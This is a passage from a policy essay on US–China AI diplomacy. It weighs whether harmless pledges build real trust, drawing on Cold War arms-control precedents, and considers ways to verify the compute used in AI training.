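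Talks could drift into binding limits, as R Street fears, without anyone deciding that they should. After years of exchanging test methods and incident reports, officials would come to like their counterparts, and they would see a long record of kept promises as a reason to accept a larger one without inspections.

Many supporters of small pledges want them to lead to larger ones. Kennedy (1963) hoped that "other more encompassing measures" would follow the hotline. ChinaTalk expects repeated, demonstrated cooperation to build enough trust to tackle harder, contingent problems. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wants limited initiatives to build working-level trust through practice.

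A record of keeping harmless pledges is poor evidence that a country is reliable. Suppose an American official thinks Beijing is equally likely to be a reliable partner or an opportunist. A reliable partner keeps an easy pledge 95 per cent of the time and an opportunist 90 per cent, because neither has much reason to break it. After five kept pledges, the official's confidence that Beijing is reliable should rise only from 50 to 57 per cent. Now suppose a pledge is harder to keep, so that an opportunist would keep it only 40 per cent of the time and a reliable partner still 95 per cent. Seeing Beijing keep one such pledge should raise the official's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent.

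The Cold War record does not suggest that governments usually make this mistake. The United States signed the test ban 46 days after the hotline agreement, but the ban did not cover underground tests, which Washington could not reliably detect. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused the Soviet navy of eight violations of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, most or all of them around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea.

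American officials considered postponing that year's review in Moscow, but a Pentagon lawyer replied that a delay might let the Soviets claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the review was the proper place to complain. Winkler writes that the delegation went, raised the violations and declined the lavish social programme. Carter had shelved SALT II, so the working trust between the navies had not spread to nuclear weapons.

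The agreement did give the Soviet navy something to protect. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought the Soviet navy valued a relationship with the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services. American officials who run an AI channel could also become protective of it, and slow to accuse Beijing of breaking some other promise. Washington could reduce that risk by having different officials judge whether China was complying, and by asking the four questions again for each new commitment, regardless of how earlier ones had gone.

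A harmless pledge can also have a political drawback that the four questions don't cover. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that signing a version of the 1972 deal with China would raise the Chinese navy's standing by suggesting that it was on a par with the American and former Soviet navies. An AI dialogue similarly recognises China as a leading AI power, which seems a small concession when Chinese models are only months behind.

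### Whether safe pledges change anything

The opposite complaint is that a promise adds nothing if the government would act the same way without it. Brookings largely concedes this in its account of the Lima statement. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the dialogue with Tsinghua, calls the statement "largely symbolic", but thinks it showed that the two countries can agree on unacceptable risks.

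The complaint is weaker for commitments that work only if both sides take part. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have built a hotline alone. The Incidents at Sea Agreement changed how both navies behaved. In a standing dialogue on AI of the kind Godek and Elmgren propose, the two governments would agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards, none of which one government can do by itself. A joint DNA screening standard would make it harder for a buyer refused by an American company to turn to a Chinese one.

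Even so, none of the safe commitments would slow the race to automate AI research, which people such as Dario Amodei most fear. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to take up that subject. Discussing it is safe because talking commits nobody to stop work. Agreeing to a limit would have to wait for better verification, which narrow cooperation could help produce.

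In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two treaties capping the size of such explosions had gone unratified since the 1970s, partly because the US government doubted it could check Soviet compliance. The Senate approved both in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules.

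A similar experiment on AI might compare ways of proving how much computation a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a weakness in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Each side could then test the tools itself before relying on the results.
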